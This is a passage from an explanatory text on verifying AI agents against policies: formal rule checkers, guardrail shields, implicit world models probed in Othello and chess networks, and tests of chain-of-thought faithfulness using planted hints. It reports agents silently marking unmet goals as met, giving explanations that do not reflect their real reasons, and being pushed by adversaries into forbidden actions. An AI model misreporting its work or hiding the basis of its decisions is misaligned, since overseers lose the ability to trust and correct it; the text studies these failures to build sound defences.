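Formal policies are hard to review, and even the administrators responsible for them often struggle to tell whether a policy permits exactly what they intend. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied policies that set who may use which files and services in a cloud system. Language models explained these policies fluently but could not reason precisely about what the policies allowed. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that uses formal analysis to work out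 which requests a policy permits, has a language model simplify the description, and rejects any simplification that does not cover nearly the same requests. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39 to 93 per cent on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

A shop could do something similar with little effort by showing the manager cases instead of formulas. A manager who sees "bought 1 March, delivered 8 March, refund on 3 April: blocked" will know at once whether the shop wants that result.

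### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon sells autoformalization as a service. Its Automated Reasoning checks test what a chatbot tells a customer about a policy, which a shield on tool calls does not cover. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers. The developers describe the system and its results in more detail in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues).

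The service splits a policy into passages, has a language model turn each into variables and logical rules, and merges the results. Experts can then inspect the rules in template English, review warnings about contradictions, and try test cases that a solver generates. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into a premise and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations and, if enough of them agree, tests whether the conclusion follows from the policy.

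In An and colleagues' example, park admission costs $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. People over 65 get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half the fee in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value and are sold in multiples of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 per cent off. A 10 per cent tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that the money is not enough.

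The solver reports that the chatbot's answer does not follow from the policy, because paying partly with credits lowers the total. Without credits, the visit costs $35.75, which is consistent with the chatbot's answer. With credits, the fee is $38.125. The visitor covers $15 of it with credits that cost $9, pays the remaining $23.125 in cash and owes tax on $32.125, for a total of about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

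The example also depends on what "final expense" means, though the solver's arithmetic is correct under either interpretation. The formal version taxes what the visitor spends. If the term meant the admission fee, the tax would be $3.81 instead of $3.21, the total would be $35.94, and the chatbot's answer would be right.

An and colleagues aim above all to avoid approving wrong answers. They measure this with a quantity they call soundness,

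$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}},$$

and report these results on ConditionalQA-logic, a benchmark with 1,131 valid answers and 558 that are not.

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness (per cent) | Valid answers approved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4 | 14.9 |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4 | 28.0 |
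| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1 | 55.0 |

Soundness is a lenient measure, because a checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. Of the answers that Amazon's strictest setting approved, 5.6 per cent were wrong, compared with 7.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So Amazon's setting made fewer wrong approvals mostly because it approved fewer answers. Its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were right, was 42.4 per cent. The "99%" in the announcement may rest on other tests, but a buyer should ask which measure it refers to.

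A bank that sends every unapproved answer to a human might accept this caution, but the refund shop's checker would fail to confirm about 85 per cent of good answers.

### How many rules a program can enforce

Translation only matters for rules that have some formal content. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) investigates how many do. It starts with the benchmarks researchers use to test the security and safety of tool-using agents, on the reasonable assumption that these show what the field thinks an agent's rules are.

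The researchers searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 413 candidates. They used GPT-5-nano to screen out papers that proposed no benchmark; its labels closely matched a person's on a sample of 100. They then inspected the remaining 301 by hand and kept 80.

| What the benchmark tells the agent | Benchmarks | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 49 | 61 |
| General goals only | 19 | 24 |
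| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 | 6 |
| Verifiable rules for a single task | 2 | 3 |
| Unclear | 5 | 6 |

The first two rows make up the headline finding that 85 per cent of benchmarks do not state verifiable requirements. A typical goal forbids "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". In other benchmarks, the rules have to be guessed from the scoring, which can be inconsistent. In one task in CRMArenaPro, a test for sales assistants, the agent must refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified. In another, it must answer a nearly identical question, so no rule could satisfy both tasks.

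The 85 per cent figure is less bad than it sounds, since a benchmark may deliberately test whether a model behaves decently without instructions. But a company can't use such a benchmark to find out whether an agent will follow the company's own rules.

In the second part of the study, Hong and colleagues checked three policies one requirement at a time: τ²-bench's airline policy, CAR-bench's policy for an in-car voice assistant, and a policy for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench had no policy, so they had language models write one. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 42 of the 51 airline requirements, 17 of the 18 for the car assistant and 34 of the 57 for the medical assistant, or 93 of 126 (74 per cent) overall.

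Simple measures are enough for 88 of the 93, such as checking a tool's inputs, requiring a fixed confirmation step or showing a prewritten message. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or a system that tracks where information flows. Much of the difficulty of translating rules into temporal logic may therefore be avoidable, at least for customer service.

The airline figure seems to conflict with Kang, Yu and Hwang's finding that 29 of 43 requirements in the same policy depend on the conversation or on earlier results. The main reason is probably that Hong and colleagues change the system. Software asks the customer to confirm, so confirmation doesn't depend on interpreting a chat message. They also add inputs to some tools. To cancel a ticket, for example, the agent must supply the customer's ID, and the code compares it with the ticket's owner. An agent that copies the owner's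 ID from the ticket will pass this check whoever the customer is, so the ID should come from the login.

The remaining 33 requirements, or 26 per cent, fall into four groups:

- rules about tone and manner, such as staying neutral
- bans on making things up
- rules about the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's
- rules that need common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it

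Hong and colleagues point out that a company can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that code can enforce it. For example, code could block compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". But this would refuse a customer who wrote "I want my money back for the hotel", so the company has again replaced its rule with a different one.

The 74 per cent figure comes from three policies, one of them artificial, from the small minority of benchmarks with checkable rules. Without the artificial policy, the share rises to 86 per cent (59 of 69). A typical company manual could be much vaguer than these policies.

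### What the guardrails did to task success

In the third part, Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without these checks. The table gives percentages, and its violations column covers only rules that the checks can enforce.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Success, no checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52 | 36 | 48 |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20 | 68 | 70 |
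| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21 | 59 | 72 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23 | 59 | 67 |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero in every case, but only because the checks both define violations and block them. The result therefore does not test whether the code captures the policy. CAR-bench's own policy score, which relies partly on a language model as judge, is more informative, and it rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

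Task success did not fall in any of the tests, which is the more useful finding because people often worry that restrictions make agents less capable. The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant. Those on the 50 airline tasks are not, and GPT-5's two-point gain there amounts to one additional task. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries something permitted instead of finishing with a wrong result.

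Hong and colleagues left ten of the enforceable medical rules out of the code because they lacked the expertise, for example to list the right dosage units for each drug. Formalizing some rules still required expert knowledge.

### Contract review in three separate steps

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026), a system from Fujitsu, reviews non-disclosure agreements against a company's internal guidelines. It keeps the steps of the formal check separate, which makes it easier to find out whether a wrong answer came from the rule, the facts or the logic. It is unrelated to Kang, Yu and Hwang's neural checker of the same name.

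**Formalization** happens once. A language model turns each guideline into a structured rule, rewrites it to capture the underlying concern instead of the particular wording, and translates it into logic. In one example, the company objects to contracts that treat information as confidential without anyone having to label it. The rule raises a flag if

$$(W \wedge \neg M) \;\vee\; (O \wedge \neg C) \;\vee\; V,$$

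where $W$ means that the contract covers written information, $M$ that it requires such information to carry a confidentiality mark, $O$ that it covers spoken information, $C$ that it requires written confirmation of what was said, and $V$ that it waives labelling altogether.

During **interpretation**, a language model answers one true-or-false question per letter for each contract and cites the supporting text. It never decides whether the contract complies.

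**Checking** is the job of a solver, which puts the answers into the formula.

Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 95 guidelines and five real contracts, which gave 475 decisions verified by the company's legal team. It was right 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 76 per cent for the best direct prompt to the same model, GPT-4.1. These accuracy figures look better than they are, because a reviewer who called every clause compliant would have scored 86.5 per cent. Malik and colleagues also report that roughly 70 per cent of decisions were compliant, which does not fit their own baseline. F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real problems that get a flag, is a better measure. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 and the best prompt 42.9, mostly because the prompts flagged far too much.

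It was also more consistent. Over ten runs, it got 92.1 per cent of decisions right every time, compared with 69.1 per cent for the plain prompt.

Stating the rule clearly accounted for nearly half the gain in accuracy. When Malik and colleagues added the rewritten rule to the prompt, with no symbolic step, accuracy rose from 76.1 to 84.4 per cent. The full system added another nine points, but it also broke each decision into small questions, and the experiment does not separate the effect of those questions from that of the solver.

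The separation helped reviewers distinguish problems that would have been hard to tell apart from a model's overall verdict alone. In one case, a question asked whether information had to be marked "at the time of disclosure", a condition the guideline did not contain, and rewording the question fixed the problem. In another, the model answered every question correctly but the formula combined the answers too broadly, so the reviewers simplified the formula. In a third, the rule worked as intended, but the lawyers decided that this contract needed no action, so they recorded an exception and left the rule unchanged.

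The automatic tests would not have caught the second fault. For each rule, Malik and colleagues wrote one passage that should trigger it. This can reveal a rule that never fires, but not one that fires too often. All the evidence comes from one company's confidential guidelines, so nobody else can repeat the test.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious form of this programme would extend formal guarantees from a company's rules to the effects of an AI system on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may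 be a probability. If $M$ is the world model, $\pi$ the system's way of acting and $\varphi$ the specification, the proof might establish that

$$P_{M,\pi}(\varphi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

for some very small $\varepsilon$.

MENTOR applies this approach on a small scale. Its world model lists the results each tool can return, its specification is the set of translated rules, and its analysis of the game shows which calls keep compliance possible. This is manageable because a booking agent's world is a few tools and a database.

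Most of the difficulty is in the model, the subscript $M$, because a proof covers only what the model includes. Proving that an agent's emails will harm nobody would require a model of the people who read them. Even where science supplies good laws, as in much of engineering, the model also needs accurate measurements of the current situation. An intelligent system or a human attacker may also find the effects that the model leaves out. Writing the specification is no easier, because "harm" is much more like R5 than R3.

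Supporters reasonably reply that the model need not be exact if it errs on the side of caution. As with a shield, a model that allows for too many outcomes makes the system less useful but not less safe. Developers can also restrict the system to a setting they understand, such as a power grid, and hand control to a simple backup when observations stop matching the model. AI systems can help write the models and find the proofs, and developers don't have to trust those proofs because a small program can check each step.

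The last reply holds for proofs but not for models and specifications. A proof checker would not detect that the 30 days run from the wrong date, so people would have to review formal descriptions far larger than the ones cloud administrators already find hard. The reply about caution also has a limit, because in an open-ended setting, a model that accounts for everything that might happen would rule out almost every action.

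In 2026 the approach works in bounded settings. The pipeline that Bayat and colleagues built for controlling physical machines has all three parts, and one of its authors, Alessandro Abate, also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. Software first replaces the machine's continuous range of positions and speeds with a finite model. A language model translates the user's request into temporal logic, the user confirms the translation, and an algorithm searches for a controller that satisfies the formula in every case the finite model allows. If it finds one, the controller is correct by construction. The translation has no such guarantee, and the best language model got it wrong about three times in ten on their benchmark.

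General-purpose agents are much further away. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 benchmarks for such agents, and none stated verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. An agent that can run any program and write to anyone has too many possible effects for a short list, and a proof about it would need a world model that nobody has written yet.

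## Whether an agent's internal representations stay consistent

Proving something about an agent requires a model of its world, and the network may already have learned a rough one during training. Researchers call this an implicit world model. To handle a refund, for example, a language model must infer from the conversation whether the customer has passed verification and how much the shop has already refunded. An agent with a consistent representation encodes the same situation the same way every time and uses that encoding to decide what to do. Researchers have looked for implicit world models mostly in board games and street maps, where a program can compute the true state after every move.

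### How to read a board out of a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players capture each other's discs by enclosing them in a line. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, in order, without the rules or any description of the board. After training, the model's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. Memorization cannot explain this, because a second model, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

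To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, the researchers used probing. At each layer, the network turns the moves so far into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate classifier that takes these numbers and guesses what is on a given square. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $W$ is a table of weights learned from sample games, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe is right about games it has not seen, the activations contain the information.

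Linear probes that chose between "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. A more flexible probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained network and about a quarter of the time on an untrained one, so its low error depended on the network's training and not on the probe alone.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why earlier linear probes of Othello-GPT had failed. The model represents discs as "mine" and "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. With those categories, a linear probe was 99.6 per cent accurate. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong categories.

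A successful probe has a different weakness, because a network can contain information that it never uses. Intervention tests for this. Nanda and colleagues took the direction $d$ that their probe associates with "mine" and added it to the activations at every layer,

$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A square that had read as the opponent's now read as the player's own. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit there were 2.72 errors per position on average, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. With it there were 0.10. Othello-GPT evidently acts on the board it represents.

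The network does not always seem to need the whole board, though. From about the middle of the game, its legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also learned simpler methods for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves.

A shop with access to its agent's weights could do the same. It would train a probe for "identity verified" on many conversations, push the activations towards "not verified", and see whether the agent stops opening orders. If the agent still opens them, the probe has found something that does not control that decision.

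### Same state, same future

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised a test that needs only a network's predictions. It relies on the Myhill-Nerode theorem about state machines. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and for any two different states, some continuation is allowed by only one of them.

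Suppose the shop refunds a 60-dollar order in steps of 20 dollars. Because R3 limits total refunds to the price paid, the order has four possible states. At each step the agent can pay a refund (P) or send a message (M).

| Refunded so far | Allowed next | Further refunds allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | P or M | 3 |
| $20 | P or M | 2 |
| $40 | P or M | 1 |
| $60 | M | 0 |

The histories PMP and MPP both lead to the 40-dollar state, so the agent may pay once more after either, but not twice. A network that allows two more payments (PP) after PMP but forbids them after MPP makes a compression error, because it treats one state as two.

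The histories P and PP lead to different states. The continuation PP is allowed after P, where it brings the total to 60 dollars, but not after PP, where it would bring the total to 80. A network that fails to distinguish the two histories makes a distinction error.

A network that has no memory and always allows both P and M would be right in three out of four states on a test of single next steps. It would also make no compression errors, because it treats all histories alike, and only the distinction test would reveal its lack of memory.

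Vafa and colleagues turn these errors into scores. For two histories that lead to the same state, *compression precision* is 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both and 0 otherwise. For two histories that lead to different states, the researchers list the shortest continuations that the rules allow after the first but not the second. *Distinction recall* is the share of these that the network also allows after the first but not the second. The network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent.

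They applied the test to three networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, written as sequences such as "east, north, north". One network was trained only on shortest routes, one on shortest routes on a map with slightly altered distances, and one on random walks. The scores are percentages.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the location | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
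|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

By the older measures, shown in the two left-hand columns of scores, all three networks have learned the city's street map. The first also found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. Yet all three often treated two routes to the same corner as if they led to different places. The map the researchers drew from the random-route network's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Random errors do not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the real one.

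The faults had practical effects. With a 1 per cent chance of a forced detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 per cent to under 70. The network trained on random routes did much better. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly on both. A company that trains its agent only on smooth, efficient refunds may therefore get one that loses track when a customer does something odd.

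The team also gave seating puzzles to eight language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but had a compression precision of only 21 per cent. The best score was 53 per cent, although the paper's text says that no model exceeded 40. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the 1 per cent threshold is strict, since a model fails if it gives a forbidden step a probability of 2 per cent. Such a model would rarely take that step, but rare errors might still matter to a shop that processes thousands of refunds a day.

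### What networks learn instead

A follow-up by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a network generalizes to a new task. The researchers gave each state a random label, trained the network further on a small sample of labelled histories, and checked whether it gave the same label to other histories that led to the same state. A network that organizes its experience by state should easily label these histories consistently.

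One test world was a line of five positions, where each token meant a step left, a step right or no move. Every network made only legal moves, but their scores for treating equal states alike varied, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48. An LSTM, an older type that updates a running memory after each token, scored 0.78.

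In the most striking example, a transformer trained on simulated solar systems predicted orbits almost perfectly. The team then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance, whereas Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$.

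In Othello, the networks tended to merge different boards that have the same legal next moves. A network the team trained to write out the board often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. In the refund example, the 20-dollar and 40-dollar states also share their next steps, so a network trained to predict the next step might merge them too. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls this kind of failure "state aliasing" and warns that it makes a model's predictions drift from reality unnoticed.

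This is consistent with the intervention results, because Othello-GPT can use its internal representation of the board to choose moves and still fail to use it for a different task. Likewise, an agent might use its representation of "identity verified" when deciding whether to open an order but not when writing a summary for a supervisor.

### A chess network that ignores its own board

Results from chess are less reassuring. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks using different sets of games and training goals. They called a network sound if it makes a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. An average over ordinary games cannot establish this, so they had a program play White against each network, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

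None of the networks was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but for most of the 24 networks, at least one kind of attacker forced an illegal move in nearly every game. The most robust network was trained on 16 million human games. Against the strongest attacker, it made an illegal move in about 35 per cent of games that began with familiar openings and about 80 per cent of those that began with 30 random moves by each side. Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although a representation of the board should not depend on how many moves it took to reach that position.

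Probes could read the board from these networks, but the networks seemed to make little use of it. Balogh and Jelasity calculated which small changes to the last layer's activations would correct the probe's board and which would correct the predicted move. The two kinds of change had almost unrelated directions. Training a network to report the board alongside its moves hardly improved its soundness.

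In another attack, White chose moves to confuse the probe. For the networks trained on the largest datasets, 81 to 98 per cent of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read out. The networks therefore usually contained the information needed to rule out these moves, but made them anyway. An ordinary program that checked each move against the probed board would have caught most of these errors, but the paper did not test such a hybrid.

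The results may differ from those for Othello-GPT partly because the researchers examined different layers. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, while the chess probes read only the last one, where a network may have finished using its representation of the board. The chess networks were also small and trained only on chess. Still, an attacker that searches for weak spots is a fair model of a fraudster, who can try many stories on a refund agent until one works.

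### Why length is a problem for a network of fixed depth

A state machine handles events one after another, whereas a transformer processes the whole text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot be updating the board move by move, because a 60-move game would need 60 layers and the model has eight.

Many states do not require step-by-step updating. For R1, the network only has to find a successful identity check somewhere in the conversation. For R3, it has to add up the refunds, in any order. The task is harder when the order of events matters, as when a warehouse agent reads a log of swaps between five loading bays and has to report where one pallet is now. No single entry contains the answer, because each swap moves whatever the earlier ones left in those bays.

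There is a faster method than going through the log line by line. Two consecutive swaps amount to one rearrangement of the bays, so a network can combine entries 1 and 2, entries 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time. It then combines the results in pairs. For $n$ entries this takes

$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

rounds, which is six for 60 entries and 20 for a million. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that shallow transformers can in theory represent any finite state machine on inputs of a given length with shortcuts of this kind.

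But the number of rounds grows with the length of the log, while the number of layers stays fixed. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of constant depth can handle. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If it is, no such transformer can track the pallets through logs of every length in a single pass.

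A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. If it writes down the position of every pallet after each swap, the next step requires only the latest list and the next entry. The model also runs through all its layers again for each new token, so the amount of sequential computation grows with the length of the reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer can simulate any finite state machine if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

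An agent's tools often supply such steps. If the payment tool returns "total refunded: $40" each time, the model can read the state from the text instead of reconstructing it. When the model writes the state itself, any mistake stays in the text, and later steps may build on it. The theory covers only what a transformer could represent, so we still have to look at what training produces.

### Variables inside networks

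In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas (2025) trained language models on this problem of tracking swaps, and the models learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements layer by layer, much like the pairing method. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then narrowed down the rest. Models that used the first method tended to generalize better to longer sequences. The researchers could steer a model towards either method by first training it on a suitable preliminary task, so developers may have some control over how a network tracks state.

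Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found something like the variables that Gary Marcus thought neural networks lacked. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they gave language models short patterns of unrelated tokens, such as "dax, wug, dax", and asked them to continue a new example of the same pattern. The models used three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Heads in early layers replace each token with an abstract role, such as "the first item". Heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers look up the token that currently fills it. Like a rule stated over variables, this works for words the model has never seen in that pattern.

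These results weaken the claim that only handwritten symbols can provide variables. They provide less evidence about whether a role keeps its value over a 40-step refund conversation. If the role is "the customer's original card" and the customer mentions three cards, the last stage can still fetch the wrong one.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a shared workspace of verbalizable representations, which a language model can put into words. If an agent held "this customer is not verified" in such a workspace, its reply and its next tool call could draw on the same representation. This would make contradictions less likely, such as the one in the tablet case, where the agent promised a refund that the policy forbade. To show that a real agent works this way, researchers would have to edit the representation and check that both the reply and the tool call change.

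### A state machine with the wrong facts

A hybrid agent avoids most of these questions by keeping the state in a program. If $q_{t-1}$ is the state of a monitor like the ones that enforce R1 and R4, and $e_t$ is the next event, the new state is

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, e_t),$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed table. Two histories that lead to the same state have the same future, because the program looks at nothing else. The monitor therefore scores 100 per cent on both of Vafa and colleagues' tests by construction, after ten events or ten million. It also acts on its state, as long as the harness obeys it.

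Models seem to do better when given such structure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, asked eight models to run a simulated world by turning story events into correct changes to an explicit world state. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed the built-in structure. Every model was worst at checking which events cause which.

However, the guarantee covers only the events that reach the program, which a person or another system has to supply. If a language model wrongly labels a message "customer confirmed", the monitor still moves to the next state. These errors compound, as wrong steps do, so a monitor that depends on 20 labels, each right 99 per cent of the time, can end up in the wrong state in nearly one case in five.

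Consistency can make such a mistake worse. The monitor never reprocesses earlier messages, so a false "confirmed" stays until a rule or a person resets it. A network processes the conversation again at every call, so at the next call it may correctly interpret the customer's "I'd confirm if the amount were right" as conditional.

Anand and colleagues measured how much this matters for MENTOR's labelling model, which turns free text into formal events. They kept the agent (Qwen3) and the formal rules the same and changed only the labelling model. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed correctly in all three attempts.

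| Labelling model | Clinic | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 39 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for labelling | 68 | 44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 44 |

In the clinic, two of the labelling models made the shield almost useless. The agent did far better without a shield, completing 33 per cent of the clinic tasks in all five attempts. In retail, the choice of labelling model hardly mattered, probably because the retail tools return structured data that needs little interpretation. A shield that a company has tested thoroughly in one department could therefore fail in another, even with equally good formulas.

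### Right answers from confused concepts

A network that supplies concepts to a symbolic rule can learn the wrong concepts and still get every answer right if developers train it only on the rule's final answers. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) analysed these failures, which they call reasoning shortcuts, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. In a driving example, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time it should. The mistake becomes dangerous when the network is used in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights if the road is clear.

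The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose a case goes to a human if the customer reports an injury ($I$) or threatens legal action ($L$):

$$\text{escalate} = I \vee L.$$

The developers train a new classifier on past messages, labelled only by whether each case went to a human. It swaps the two concepts, so that $\hat I = L$ and $\hat L = I$. Since $L \vee I$ is the same as $I \vee L$, it still escalates exactly the right cases, and no amount of testing the rule would reveal the swap.

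The swap is only one of many possibilities. Each message has one of four combinations of the two concepts. The combination "neither" has to stay as it is, because it is the only one that does not lead to escalation. The classifier can map each of the other three to any of those three, so

$$3^3 = 27$$

different ways of reading the messages fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is correct. A year later, the shop decides that injuries must also go to its product-safety team. The confused system sends that team the legal threats and leaves the injuries out.

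Marconato and colleagues show that training on several tasks at once helps. In the shop's example, if the classifier also has to get the safety team's cases right from the start, only four of the 27 readings remain. Adding a rule that sends legal threats to the lawyers leaves only the correct reading. Labelling some messages directly as injuries or threats would work too, but takes staff time. BEARS (2024), a later method, trains several networks that agree on the answers but may differ on the concepts. Where they differ, the data don't determine what a concept means, and the system can report low confidence.

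A modern language model has already learned what "injury" means, so it is less likely to swap it with another concept than a classifier trained from scratch is. The risk is higher for a company's own categories. If a policy distinguishes "goodwill credit" from "service credit" but every tested rule treats them alike, correct decisions are no evidence that the agent can tell them apart.

### Checking the facts

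A similar problem affects agents that follow a goal graph. The graph requires verification before the refund, but a language model decides whether verification has happened. Leung and colleagues consider silent misclassification of goals the most dangerous failure in such a system. The model marks a goal as met when it is not, the software moves on, and an auditor later sees a path through the graph with every prerequisite marked as met. They think this is most likely when a goal is ambiguously worded, when nothing in the context can confirm that it was met, or when the evidence lies far back in a long run.

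Their main remedy is to require an observed outcome before an important goal counts as met. The refund agent could not tick "customer refunded" itself, even after calling the payment tool or writing that the money was on its way. The software would tick the goal when the payment system returned a receipt for the right amount. Leung and colleagues do not test this proposal, but MENTOR already does something similar. Its duty to book a trip stays open until the booking tool confirms success.

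MENTOR's patient registrations provide some evidence that such checks work. In Qwen3's unshielded runs, the agent often submitted registrations whose insurance and other statuses differed from what its own lookups had returned. A rule that blocked such registrations removed these mismatches. This is unsurprising, because the rule blocks the same fault that the researchers counted, but the result does show that the trace already contained the correct facts and that a simple comparison was enough to make the agent use them.

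When the fact arrives as free text, further training can improve the labelling model at modest cost. Anand and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-4B labeller in the table to copy GPT-4.1's labels on other domains, and it came within two points of GPT-4.1 mini in the clinic. But the small model also learns any mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes consistently.

A payment system can confirm that 80 dollars left the account, but no tool can confirm that a customer is in hardship or, in an example from Leung and colleagues, that "the environment is safe". Leung and colleagues suggest that the agent hand such cases to a person whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. This would catch cases where the model is unsure, but it would miss the errors of a classifier that has learned to label every injury a legal threat with high confidence.

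## What an agent's explanations and records show

A person who takes over such a case, or reviews it a month later, has to rely on the explanations and records the agent left. In an ordinary case, such as an 80-dollar refund for a jacket bought 12 days earlier, the reviewer may want to know what the agent did, why it did it, or what it would have done if the jacket had been bought 34 days earlier. Interpretability covers all three questions, but an agent that does well on one can do very badly on another.

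### What happened, why, and what would happen next

The log records what happened. The harness, rather than the model, writes it, so a purely neural agent can have as good a log as a hybrid one.

An agent can have a record of good outcomes and still base its decisions on bad reasons. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

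Lipton distinguishes transparency, an understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a decision without showing the mechanism behind it. People's accounts of their own decisions are post-hoc, since nobody can inspect the brain activity that led to them. If the reviewer asks the refund agent why it paid, the answer is also post-hoc. The model writes a new text based on the transcript, and that text may not match the computation that produced the payment. A check like AgentLTL's can confirm that the dates and order numbers in the answer came from tool results, but those facts may not have been the reason the agent paid.

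To predict what the agent would do on day 34, the reviewer needs it to be what Lipton calls simulatable. This means a person can take the model's input and parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this for the rule "today's date minus the order date must be less than 30", but not for a language model with billions of weights.

### Testing a chain of thought with planted hints

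The chain of thought looks like the best candidate for an account of why, because the model writes it before acting. Researchers test whether it is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with something added that points to a particular answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint presumably made the difference, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is

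$$\frac{\text{switched to the hinted answer and mentioned the hint}}{\text{switched to the hinted answer}}.$$

The shop could run the same test. Suppose the agent refuses a late refund, but pays when the customer adds "your colleague already approved this". If the chain of thought discusses only the condition of the jacket, the reviewer cannot tell from it why the agent paid.

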